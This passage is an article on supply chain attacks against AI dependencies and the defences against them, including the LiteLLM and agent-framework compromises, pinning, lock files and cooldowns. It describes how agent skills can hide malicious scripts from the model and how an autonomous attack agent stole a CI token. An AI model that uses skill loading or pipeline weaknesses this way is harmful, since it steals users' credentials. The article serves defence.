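# Vetting AI packages, models and agent skills from public marketplaces: security criteria and recent supply chain incidents

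## What an AI dependency is and how it can run hostile code

An AI dependency is a part that an AI system needs in order to run and that somebody outside the project made. Most developers build AI applications partly from code on the Python Package Index (PyPI), trained models from Hugging Face and, since late 2025, agent skills from sites such as ClawHub. These sites are marketplaces in the sense that almost anyone can publish there, mostly without prior review.

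A package is a bundle of program code. A model is a file, or a set of files, holding the numbers ("weights") that a neural network learned in training. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and call other services as well as write text. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tools and prompt templates. A tool performs one fixed operation, such as a web search, and a prompt template is a fixed piece of text, while a skill covers a whole procedure, including when to start and stop.

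In a supply chain attack, the attacker puts hostile code in a component that victims choose to install. The victim's own install command fetches the code, which then runs with the victim's permissions, so the attacker does not need to break into the victim's computer.

### From the install command to the first answer

A developer building a small assistant to answer questions about a folder of PDF contracts might write about fifty lines of Python and download the rest: Microsoft's Agent Framework from PyPI, an open model from Hugging Face, and a PDF-reading skill from a marketplace.

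The first command is `pip install agent-framework`. Pip, the standard Python installer, fetches the package, then the packages it needs, then whatever those need. A package that is installed because another dependency requires it is a transitive dependency, and most developers never look at theirs. Strangers' code can already run during installation, which by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", according to pip's *Secure installs*. This is because some packages arrive as source that pip has to build, and the build can execute whatever code the publisher put in it. If the developer runs pip as administrator, the build also runs as administrator, as Zahlman warns in *Python packaging*. Pip has an option to accept only ready-built packages, called wheels. This avoids the build step, but the code inside a wheel still runs later.

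A package's code normally runs when a program imports it, that is, asks for it by name, but hostile code can run sooner. On 17 November 2026 somebody published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Rami McCarthy, Scott Piper and Benjamin Read, 2026), an analysis for the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the package placed a small start-up file among the installed packages. Python processes such files every time it starts, so a credential stealer (malware that collects passwords, keys and tokens and sends them to the attacker) ran whenever anyone started Python in an environment where the package was installed, even if no program used Agent Framework.

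Next the assistant loads its model. Safetensors and GGUF, two common formats for weights, are designed to hold data rather than programs, but some older formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Many models also come with a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The assistant usually loads the weights and runs the template in its own process, so hostile code in a model file would have the same access as hostile code in a package.

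The skill comes last. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it loads. At start-up the agent reads only each skill's name and description. When a user asks which contracts expire in March, the model compares the question with those descriptions, which the skills' authors wrote. If the PDF skill looks relevant, the agent opens its main instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and follows it. The instructions may tell the agent to run a script from the folder. The model receives only the script's output, not its source code, so it can't tell if a text extractor also copied the user's login keys. The model then answers the user with a list of contracts.

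What a skill's script can access depends on the program that hosts the agent. The same skill runs in a sandbox, a walled-off environment, on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now offers file and network isolation, but users have to turn it on. A skill's author can list the tools it should use, but the standard does not require hosts to enforce the list. Users approve a skill once, and the approval carries over to later sessions and later edits of the skill. By contrast, ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, ran on their publishers' own servers, and OpenAI reviewed each one before listing it. Li and colleagues treat the move from plugins to skills as a security regression, and these differences support that view.

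### Why AI parts attract thieves

Any popular package is worth hijacking, but AI packages tend to have access to valuable secrets. Middleware, which connects an application to the companies that serve the models, needs a key for each company it calls. An agent often also has cloud credentials and a shell, which lets it run any command the user could type.

The `agent-framework` stealer gives an idea of what attackers look for on such a machine. It searched for environment variables (settings that often hold secrets) with names that pointed to OpenAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon and Microsoft's Azure cloud. It also read the environments of up to 300 other running programs and requested fresh access tokens (secret strings that let a program act for an account) from Azure for a dozen services, including Azure's AI services. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI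 in 33 minutes*, automated build servers were especially exposed because a build that installed the package during the attack ran the stealer with all of the build job's access.

The number of victims is much less certain than the method. Wiz and Aikido, which both sell protection against such attacks, put the package's normal traffic at about 190,000 to 200,000 downloads a month. The malicious versions were available for about 55 minutes. At an even rate, the package would get roughly 240 to 255 downloads in that time, an unknown share of them from repeated automated builds. The number of requests the attacker received is a better measure. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free account on a public web service, and Read and colleagues confirmed that the account captured at most 50 requests. That is still serious if some of those requests contained working cloud keys.

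Access to AI models can be an attacker's goal. Attackers hijacked LiteLLM, a widely used AI middleware tool, in March and again in October 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use.

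### Impostors and hijacks

An attacker can get a hostile part onto somebody's machine in two basic ways. One is to publish an impostor, a new part whose name or description makes people take it for something useful. The other is to hijack a genuine part that many people already use, by stealing a publisher's token or tampering with the release pipeline, the automated process that builds, tests and publishes each new version. An impostor has to attract its victims one by one, as did the nearly 1,200 malicious skills that Jiang and colleagues count in one campaign against a skill marketplace. A hijacked part already has users, including those whose systems update automatically. PyPI's staff said in 2024 that the site suffers a lot of abuse, but that most of it has far less impact than an attack on a widely used project.

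In a well-known early attack on AI software, an impostor package used the exact name of a real one. PyTorch is a framework for building and running neural networks, and its developers publish a test version every night. In December 2022, the nightly version depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. Somebody registered the same name on PyPI. Pip gave PyPI precedence, so it installed the impostor even when people typed the correct command. This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. According to PyTorch, the malicious package stole environment variables, the user's login keys for remote servers, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. The theft began only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The attack affected people who installed the Linux nightly version through pip between 25 and 30 December,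 but not users of the stable version. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent anyone from repeating the attack there.

In December 2024 an attacker twice hijacked a popular computer vision library made by Ultralytics. The library had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. On 4 December the attacker used a known weakness in the project's automated GitHub workflows to get hostile code into a release. The code downloaded a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours and the second, which appeared after the first was removed, for one hour. On 7 December the attacker released two more malicious versions.

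The two rounds left different traces. As PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains, Ultralytics published with attestations, which are signed statements of which source repository and pipeline produced a file. In the first round, the attacker had poisoned a cache used during the build, so the genuine pipeline built and published the malicious files with valid attestations. In the second round, the attacker uploaded files directly, using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Those files had no attestation and matched no activity in the source repository, so a check could have exposed them, but installers did not check at the time.

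### Pins, hashes, lock files and cooldowns

Four simple controls limit what an installer will accept, and they do different jobs.

Version pinning means requiring one exact version. The requirement `agent-framework>=1.26` accepts any newer release, so a fresh install during the November attack fetched the stealer, while one pinned to `agent-framework==1.26.0` did not. A pin fixes the version number but not the files in that release. A PyPI release can contain several files, and until recently someone with a publisher's stolen token could have added a new one to a release that was years old. PyPI now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, knows of nobody who exploited this before the change.

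A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes at all. Developers can pin a dependency to an exact file by storing the file's hash locally, and pip will then reject any download that doesn't match. The hash that PyPI sends with each download protects only against accidental corruption, because an attacker who could replace the file in transit could replace that hash too. Once one package has a hash, pip requires one for every package, including transitive dependencies, because a single unchecked package would be enough to let an attacker in.

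A lock file is a generated list of the exact versions and hashes that an installer must match, so developers don't have to maintain one by hand. In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) used pip to lock two small tools and everything they depend on, which produced a 519-line file. Installing from these files is still experimental in pip, according to PyPA's *Announcement* of the same release, though other installers have long had their own lock files. A lock file fixes the versions that the marketplace supplied when the developer made it, so if one of them contained malware, every machine that installs from the file gets the malware too.

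A dependency cooldown covers that moment by making the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. Willison had published a new version of one of the tools three days earlier, so when he asked pip for a version at least four days old, he got the previous one. The delay gives other people time to find malware first. According to *pip v26.1 adds support for "Relative Dependency Cooldowns"*, most malicious uploads are removed within hours.

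The security researcher William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, as Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *package managers need to cool down*. This is good evidence for a seven-day cooldown. However, InfoQ (2026) describes the ten attacks as prominent, and an attack becomes prominent only after somebody notices it, so malware that goes undetected for months is likely to be rarer in this sample than on the marketplaces.

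Cooldowns also delay repairs, so Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, waits three days by default but lets security fixes through at once. Exemptions for trusted publishers are harder to defend, because a delay would help most when one of those publishers is hijacked. Microsoft's code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, except those from publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

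### Five questions for any part

Each of these controls answers a different doubt about a part, and it helps to keep the doubts separate:

1. Is this the part I meant?
2. Who published it?
3. Is it the file they made?
4. What does it contain and do?
5. What could it reach if it were hostile?

The November attack on `agent-framework` shows how the answers can differ. The name was right, and the files were on the project's genuine PyPI page, but Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft later confirmed nobody had authorised the two versions. Somebody who stopped at the second question would therefore have installed the stealer believing it was safe. Eight days after the attack, Microsoft was still keeping the project's source repository offline, which *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) called "a necessary precaution".

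Asking the third question would have exposed the package. The public repository had no release numbered 1.26.1, and this release lacked the source archive and matching core package that came with genuine ones. The fourth question would also have worked if a reader had wondered why a package needed a new file that ran every time Python started, although the attacker had named the malicious parts to look like routine diagnostics and changed those names in the second version. On the fifth question, the package could do far less harm in an isolated test environment with no keys than on a build server with access to a company's Azure account.

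The older cases involve other questions on the list. `torchtriton` failed the first question, but almost nobody thought to ask it because the name was correct. The first round of the Ultralytics attack is more troubling because the package and publisher were both right, and the package had a valid attestation from the project's own pipeline. Users could have caught it only by asking the last two questions.

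## LiteLLM in March 2026: malicious releases published with a stolen token

LiteLLM lets a developer write a language model request once, then translates it into the form that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider expects. Developers can use it as a library inside their own program or run it as a proxy, a server that passes on model requests from a whole organisation. A company's proxy may therefore hold the keys that all its teams use to access models. Researchers at the software security company Sonatype pointed out in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that an attacker who hijacks LiteLLM can collect those keys without breaking into any of the providers.

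On 24 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. It used a publishing token that it had stolen by hijacking a security scanner LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code. The group had not changed LiteLLM's public source code.

### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. Thousands of projects run it automatically in their release pipelines. According to the security company Trend Micro, scanners are attractive targets because they need broad access to what they scan, including configuration files and environment variables.

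According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository in late February and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials after the breach became public on 1 March, but this took a few days and it did not cancel all the old ones at once. Aqua later acknowledged that an attacker with a still-valid token could have used it to copy the new credentials.

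On 19 March TeamPCP used its remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4, and to tamper with the GitHub "action" that many projects use to run Trivy. Each version of the action has a tag, a label that points to a particular state of the source code, and anyone with enough access to the repository can repoint the tag to different code. TeamPCP repointed 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so even projects that specified an older version by its tag got the malware.

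Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the group then used the credentials from each theft to carry out the next. By 20 March it had released a self-spreading program on npm, the main marketplace for JavaScript packages. The program stole publishing tokens, found which packages each token could publish, and republished those packages with malware inside. On 23 March the group hijacked GitHub actions and editor extensions belonging to Checkmarx, another security company.

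LiteLLM's release pipeline also ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in their pipeline. It installed Trivy without pinning a version, ran the scan in the same environment as every other step, and kept the PyPI publishing token there as a permanent setting, so the scanner could read the token without needing it.

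Accounts differ on how the malicious versions reached PyPI. The threat intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) says LiteLLM's own pipeline built and published them, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. The public evidence fits a direct upload better, because neither version had a matching tag or release on GitHub. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public warning, pointed this out on the day of the attack. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), the malware in the Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM attacks contained the same encryption key, which is the strongest technical evidence that one group was behind all three.

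Three days later the group published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy. When a program imported the Telnyx library, the malware ran and fetched its main component, which was hidden in an audio file. This component stole credentials on Linux. On Windows it gave the attacker remote control of the machine, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026).

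### Two versions and a fault in the malware

TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, both with a credential stealer. In 1.82.7, the malware was in the proxy's code and ran only when a program imported the proxy, so a developer who used LiteLLM purely as a library would have installed the malware without running it. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file, of the kind attackers later put in `agent-framework`, that ran the malware whenever Python started.

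FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* goes further and treats every pip installation of 1.82.8 as an infection, because pip is a Python program. This is probably too strong, since pip starts before it installs the new file, and the malware would normally not run until the next Python process started. On a build server that may be only seconds later, but a machine that installed the package and never started Python again would not have been infected.

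Besides model keys, the malware looked for environment variables, login keys for remote servers, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. On Amazon's cloud, it also tried to retrieve any stored secrets the machine had permission to read. It encrypted what it collected and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own and had been registered the day before. It then tried to install a background program that checked every five minutes for more software to run. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed as one, the malware tried to install the same program on every machine in the cluster. Removing the LiteLLM package would therefore not have cleaned an infected machine, and the stolen keys would have kept working until their owners replaced them.

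A programming error exposed the malware. The start-up file launched a new Python process to do the stealing. That process also read the start-up file, so it launched another, and so on without limit. The result was a fork bomb, which uses up a machine's memory and processor time until the machine stops responding.

One of the machines it froze belonged to Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, which makes an AI research tool. McMahon explains in FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* that the code editor Cursor had automatically started a mostly abandoned plugin. The plugin needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so the launcher fetched the newest one, which was six minutes old. The project McMahon was working on also used LiteLLM but was safe because it required a version below 1.77.3.

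FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) is a transcript of the investigation that followed. At 11:09 McMahon switched off the laptop, which was running about 11,000 processes, and after restarting it asked Claude Code to find out why. Claude first attributed the problem to its own normal activity, then found the malicious file at 11:40. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded a fresh copy of LiteLLM into an isolated container, saw the same file, and emailed PyPI. A public warning followed four minutes later.

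The attackers tried to suppress users' reports of the malware. According to Snyk, 73 hijacked accounts posted 88 comments within 102 seconds on the GitHub page where users were discussing it. The attackers then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion.

### How long the releases were available

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. The first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package, which stops people installing it, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. Other sources give very different times:

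| Source | Time available | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | its own notice, with no method given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | a quarantine time of 11:25 UTC |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | the site's own timeline |
| Snyk | about 3 hours | a quarantine time of about 13:38 UTC |

PyPI's figure is the most credible because its staff carried out the quarantine. It also fits the transcript. Counted from the first upload at 10:39, PyPI's timeline puts the first report at 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email, and the quarantine at about 13:11. McMahon's fresh download at 11:58 rules out both shorter figures, including the one FutureSearch itself published.

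This difference affects the download counts people quote. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in PyPI's public download logs for its 46-minute window, and that figure became a headline. PyPI's count for the full period is two and a half times as high.

### How many installs were unpinned

PyPI also used its download count to estimate the share of LiteLLM installs that don't pin a version. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions had 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute, which is 46% of the usual rate (39% to 53% across the weekly range). PyPI concludes that roughly 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest version.

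The estimated unpinned share depends heavily on the usual download rate. Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,360 a minute, which would lower the share to 33%. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product, gives 95 million downloads a month. That would make the share about 36%.

A weekly average also includes nights and weekends, but the attack took place on a Tuesday, around midday in Europe and early morning in the United States. The actual rate during those hours could have been higher or lower than 1,700.

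Caching probably pushes the estimate up. Installers keep copies of files they have already downloaded, so a machine that reinstalls an old version of LiteLLM may not contact PyPI. No machine had a copy of the new versions yet, so the first unpinned install on each one had to download one. Unpinned installs would therefore make up a larger share of downloads than of installs.

Dividing the malicious downloads by all LiteLLM downloads in the same 152 minutes would measure the share more directly. The public logs record the version of each download, so anyone could do this. FutureSearch found that 1.82.8 alone had about six times as many downloads as any single safe version, but it did not publish the total for all safe versions, so its figures don't give the share.

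A third to a half therefore seems a fair range for downloads. The share of LiteLLM's users who were careless may differ, because a build server that reinstalls everything fifty times a day can count as fifty downloads.

### What CloudSEK counted

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a much larger estimate of the damage, with more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines "potentially exposed". CloudSEK, which sells a service that monitors AI systems for such exposures, says the data came through its intelligence sources and covers the hijacked versions of Trivy, Checkmarx's scanner KICS and LiteLLM. It matched the records to companies and rated its confidence in each match.

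A "high confidence" rating means that CloudSEK is fairly sure whose system a record describes, not that attackers used anything from it. Volkswagen, for example, has a high-confidence entry with 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets. CloudSEK warns that the totals don't prove that every listed company suffered a successful attack.

The figure of 434,000 pipelines appears to be a mistaken count of files. The security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153 GB archive of the stolen data, and InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that it contained 433,909 files. One pipeline can produce many files, because each run can leave a new one. Hudson Rock could link 118,829 of the pipeline runs to 2,488 company domains, an average of nearly 48 runs per domain. The number of separate pipelines must therefore be well below 434,000, though nobody has published it.

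Most of the exposure that CloudSEK reported came from Trivy, so the name "LiteLLM breach", which both CloudSEK and Hudson Rock use, is also misleading. SOCRadar examined the dates in 2,188 company records and found that 2,085 of the companies (95%) were already in the data before 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after TeamPCP published the malicious version of Trivy. At most 103 companies first appeared on or after 24 March, and some of those may have lost their data through another tool.

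The malicious LiteLLM releases may still have done considerable harm. Companies already exposed through Trivy could have lost more secrets through LiteLLM, and many files in the archive contain secrets but nothing that identifies their owner. The 119,000 downloads and the 2,500 companies measure different things, and neither is a count of LiteLLM's victims.

CloudSEK says the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 40 minutes. It probably took that number from LiteLLM's notice, which it cites and which gives the same figure. The figure is wrong, but this does not affect CloudSEK's totals because they come from records covering five days.

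### Confirmed harm and criminal charges

The confirmed cases are far fewer. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, found that attackers got into one of the European Commission's Amazon cloud accounts through the Trivy attack. They took about 92 GB of compressed data. SOCRadar also reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one attack in which the ransomware group Vect used credentials from TeamPCP. Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP in late March, and a seller on Telegram later advertised the stolen data. This makes further attacks plausible, but the advertisement isn't evidence that anyone used a particular key.

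On 26 August, Australian police working with the FBI arrested two men aged 21 and 23 in Western Australia and charged them as alleged members of TeamPCP. The charges against the younger man include supplying data for computer crimes, modifying data without authority and dealing with at least $100,000 in proceeds of crime, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. The FBI describes him as the group's alleged leader, and he faces between 3 and 20 years in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Australia Arrests 2 Alleged TeamPCP Hackers*.

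An FBI official said the group's code had "potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations" (iTnews, *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, 2026). Like CloudSEK's estimate, this figure refers to possible victims across the whole campaign.

### Which checks would have worked

A lock file made before 24 March would have kept the malicious versions out. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the proxy with everything it needs, also used pinned dependencies, and LiteLLM reports that the attack did not affect customers who ran it.

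In this case, pinning an old version gave more protection than checking the hash. Snyk points out that 1.82.8 would have passed pip's hash check, because the file on PyPI was the one the attackers had uploaded. A lock file created or refreshed during those two and a half hours would have pinned the malicious release.

Library maintainers can't solve this problem for their users. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. Most set a minimum version and no maximum. They had a good reason not to require one exact version, because two libraries that require different versions of LiteLLM can't be installed in the same environment. The application's developer has to lock the versions instead. No lock file protected McMahon's plugin, because the editor started it outside any project that had one.

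A three-day cooldown would also have worked, because PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after about two and a half hours and Telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes. It would have protected McMahon too if it had applied to the whole machine and not just to one project. Cooldowns were harder to use in March than they are now. The installer uv already accepted a rule such as "three days", but pip accepted only a fixed date, which users had to recalculate each time.

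Neither pip's cooldown nor uv's would have protected LiteLLM's own pipeline, because it installed Trivy through apt, a Linux package manager. A cooldown based on original release dates would also have let through the tags that TeamPCP moved on GitHub, because they carried old version numbers. A project can avoid this problem by identifying a GitHub action by the hash of its source code instead of by its tag. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff pinned LiteLLM's GitHub actions and said they would add a cooldown to the pipeline.

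Comparing versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI with the public source would have exposed both, because GitHub had no such versions. Reading the source on GitHub was not enough, since the malware was only in the PyPI files. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* advises developers to download important packages without installing them and compare the contents with the tagged source. LiteLLM later checked 20 earlier PyPI releases this way, and all matched.

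This is a good check for a handful of important packages, but few people would do it by hand for all their transitive dependencies. McMahon's plugin installed 77 packages. Software could look for missing tags automatically, but some projects publish first and add the tag later, so a missing tag is a reason to wait and investigate. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones, but attackers compromised it again in October.

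### The case for and against cooldowns

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it delays security fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit the old version, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in an otherwise favourable post. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites work by Cox and colleagues that links outdated dependencies to higher security risk. But it also cites a study by Côgo and colleagues of developers who went back to an older version after a faulty release, a step they could have avoided with a short wait.

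PyPI recommends combining cooldowns with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Like Dependabot, the update service Renovate lets security fixes through at once by default, and a developer can override a cooldown for a single installation in pip or uv. These exceptions work well when somebody has announced the flaw, but if the maintainers fix it without an announcement, the update waits with all the others. A three-day delay is probably acceptable for most projects, but riskier for a server open to the internet, because attackers can study the new version to find out what it fixed.

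Cooldowns also work only if somebody finds the malware before the waiting period ends. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that malware that waits before acting can stay hidden longer than any cooldown. Sonatype sells other forms of protection, but the LiteLLM case gives its argument some support. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that without the fork bomb, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

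The Telnyx attack is some evidence against this worry. Its malware was different, and nobody has reported a fork bomb in it, yet PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes. But by then security companies had been following TeamPCP for a week and were watching for another attack. Less noticeable malware from a new group might have gone unreported for much longer.

Critics also call waiting a form of free-riding, because others have to install new releases first and take the risk (Brockmeier, 2026). In a discussion started by carlana, an early advocate of cooldowns replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. The advocate cited LiteLLM as a case where scanners found malware without needing a victim.

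The timeline does not support that example, since the first report to PyPI seems to have come from McMahon, whose laptop the malware had frozen. Telnyx is a better example, because PyPI's system quarantined it automatically after reports from trusted security researchers. If everyone had used a cooldown in March, Telnyx would probably have been caught just as quickly, but LiteLLM might not have been.

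The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that marketplaces hold back new releases themselves. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition. With a similar queue on PyPI, scanners could examine each release before anybody installed it, and users would not have to configure anything. But the queue would also delay urgent fixes. PyPI could let some through early, but its staff would then have to decide which publishers' claims of urgency to believe.

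## LiteLLM in October 2026: a malicious release signed by the official pipeline

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline so that a stolen PyPI token would no longer be enough to publish a release. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used the rebuilt pipeline to publish version 1.107.0, which contained a credential stealer. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release, so the signature was genuine and did not protect users.

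### What Trusted Publishing and attestations establish

An ordinary publishing token works for anybody who has it, from any computer, until its owner revokes it. Trusted Publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, removes the need to store one. The project's owner tells PyPI which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed, short-lived proof of its identity. The workflow sends the proof to PyPI, which compares it with the owner's settings. If they match, PyPI returns a token that works only for that project and expires after 15 minutes.

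Trusted Publishing controls who can upload a file. An attestation lets other people check afterwards where the file came from. It contains the file's name and hash, and a signature that ties them to the workflow that published the file.

PyPI's attestations rely on Sigstore, a free public signing service. Traditional signing requires a project to keep one private key secret for years. With Sigstore, the workflow creates a new key for each job, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to the workflow's identity. The certificate names the repository, the workflow and the commit (the saved state of the repository) from which the workflow ran. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which a project can check for unexpected signatures.

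A valid attestation therefore establishes that this exact file came from this workflow, running from this commit of this repository, but not that anybody on the project read the code or that the person who started the workflow was entitled to. The certificate records the repository that holds the workflow, but not any second repository whose source code the workflow downloads and builds.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how far people can rely on the record of a build, called provenance. At level 1, the project supplies provenance, but it may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's commands. These requirements are meant to prevent interference such as the poisoned cache in the Ultralytics attack. The levels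 do not grade the source code that goes into the build, and even level 3 does not require a complete list of what the build downloaded.

LiteLLM adopted several of these protections after March. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, an account on the Korean PyTorch forum, lists a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing, immutable Docker Hub tags and signed container images. At the time, LiteLLM signed the images with Cosign, Sigstore's tool for containers, using a stored key, and gave users a command to check an image against the matching public key. It also planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". Version 1.107.0 came from LiteLLM's pipeline, so a provenance check would not have warned users.

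### From a leaked key to an approved release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's final account of the attack. It begins on 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose changes to code. LiteLLM soon noticed, overwrote the commit and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit hid the key but didn't disable it, so anyone who had already copied the file could still use it.

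The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes. LiteLLM used a token from the account that owned its whole GitHub organisation, though it could have created a separate account with narrow permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker entered the platform with the master key and copied the token, which gave owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor login did not prevent this, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the owner has passed the second check and does not ask again before sensitive changes.

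The attacker then added commits to internal repositories so that the repositories' automated workflows would reveal the secrets they used. This gave the attacker access to several other internal systems and the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. In those systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models. On 13 October, according to Park, somebody registered `litellm.dev`, the web address where the malware later sent stolen data. LiteLLM's real address ends in `.ai`.

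The attacker next targeted the repository that held the release workflow, proposing a change that would make the workflow build LiteLLM from a different repository. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, calls this other repository a "lookalike repository", following LiteLLM's first incident report. LiteLLM's strict approval rules blocked the proposal, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and made the change directly.

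Publishing the release required one more approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish releases and fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

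Relaxing the rule may not have been the decisive mistake, because, as Wang points out, an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. This is convincing as far as GitHub is concerned, since the attacker had already used the owner's token to switch off another restriction. Wang believes the attacker used separate identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. Still, removing the device rule would have given LiteLLM one more suspicious change to notice. An approval that the GitHub owner could not remove would have been a much stronger protection. For example, if PyPI had required confirmation from a physical device before releasing the files, the GitHub tokens would not have been enough.

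With Trusted Publishing, anyone who can edit and start the workflow can publish through it, even without a PyPI token. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* argued that when a workflow is the only route to PyPI, nobody can publish a malicious package with a compromised developer account, but the October attack is a clear counterexample.

Some early reports give a different origin for the attack. Park, relying on what LiteLLM believed on 21 October, wrote that the attacker found a developer's token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. LiteLLM has since said that parts of its early updates were wrong and that Wang's account replaces them.

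### How long the malware was available

The malicious release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images took until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker account. Park gives separate times for each site:

| Site | What contained the malware | Available on 21 October (UTC) |
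|---|---|---|
| PyPI | all seven wheels of version 1.107.0 | 11:39 to 13:23 |
| GitHub's container registry | images tagged `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` | 11:46 to 13:51 |
| Docker Hub | images with the same four tags | 11:46 to 14:20 |

KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) gives 14:20 for both container sites. Anyone checking old logs should use the later time.

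LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in the March attack, but in October people who ran the image tagged `main-stable` got the malware too. LiteLLM's enterprise customers, who used a private release, were unaffected.

### What a careful user would have seen

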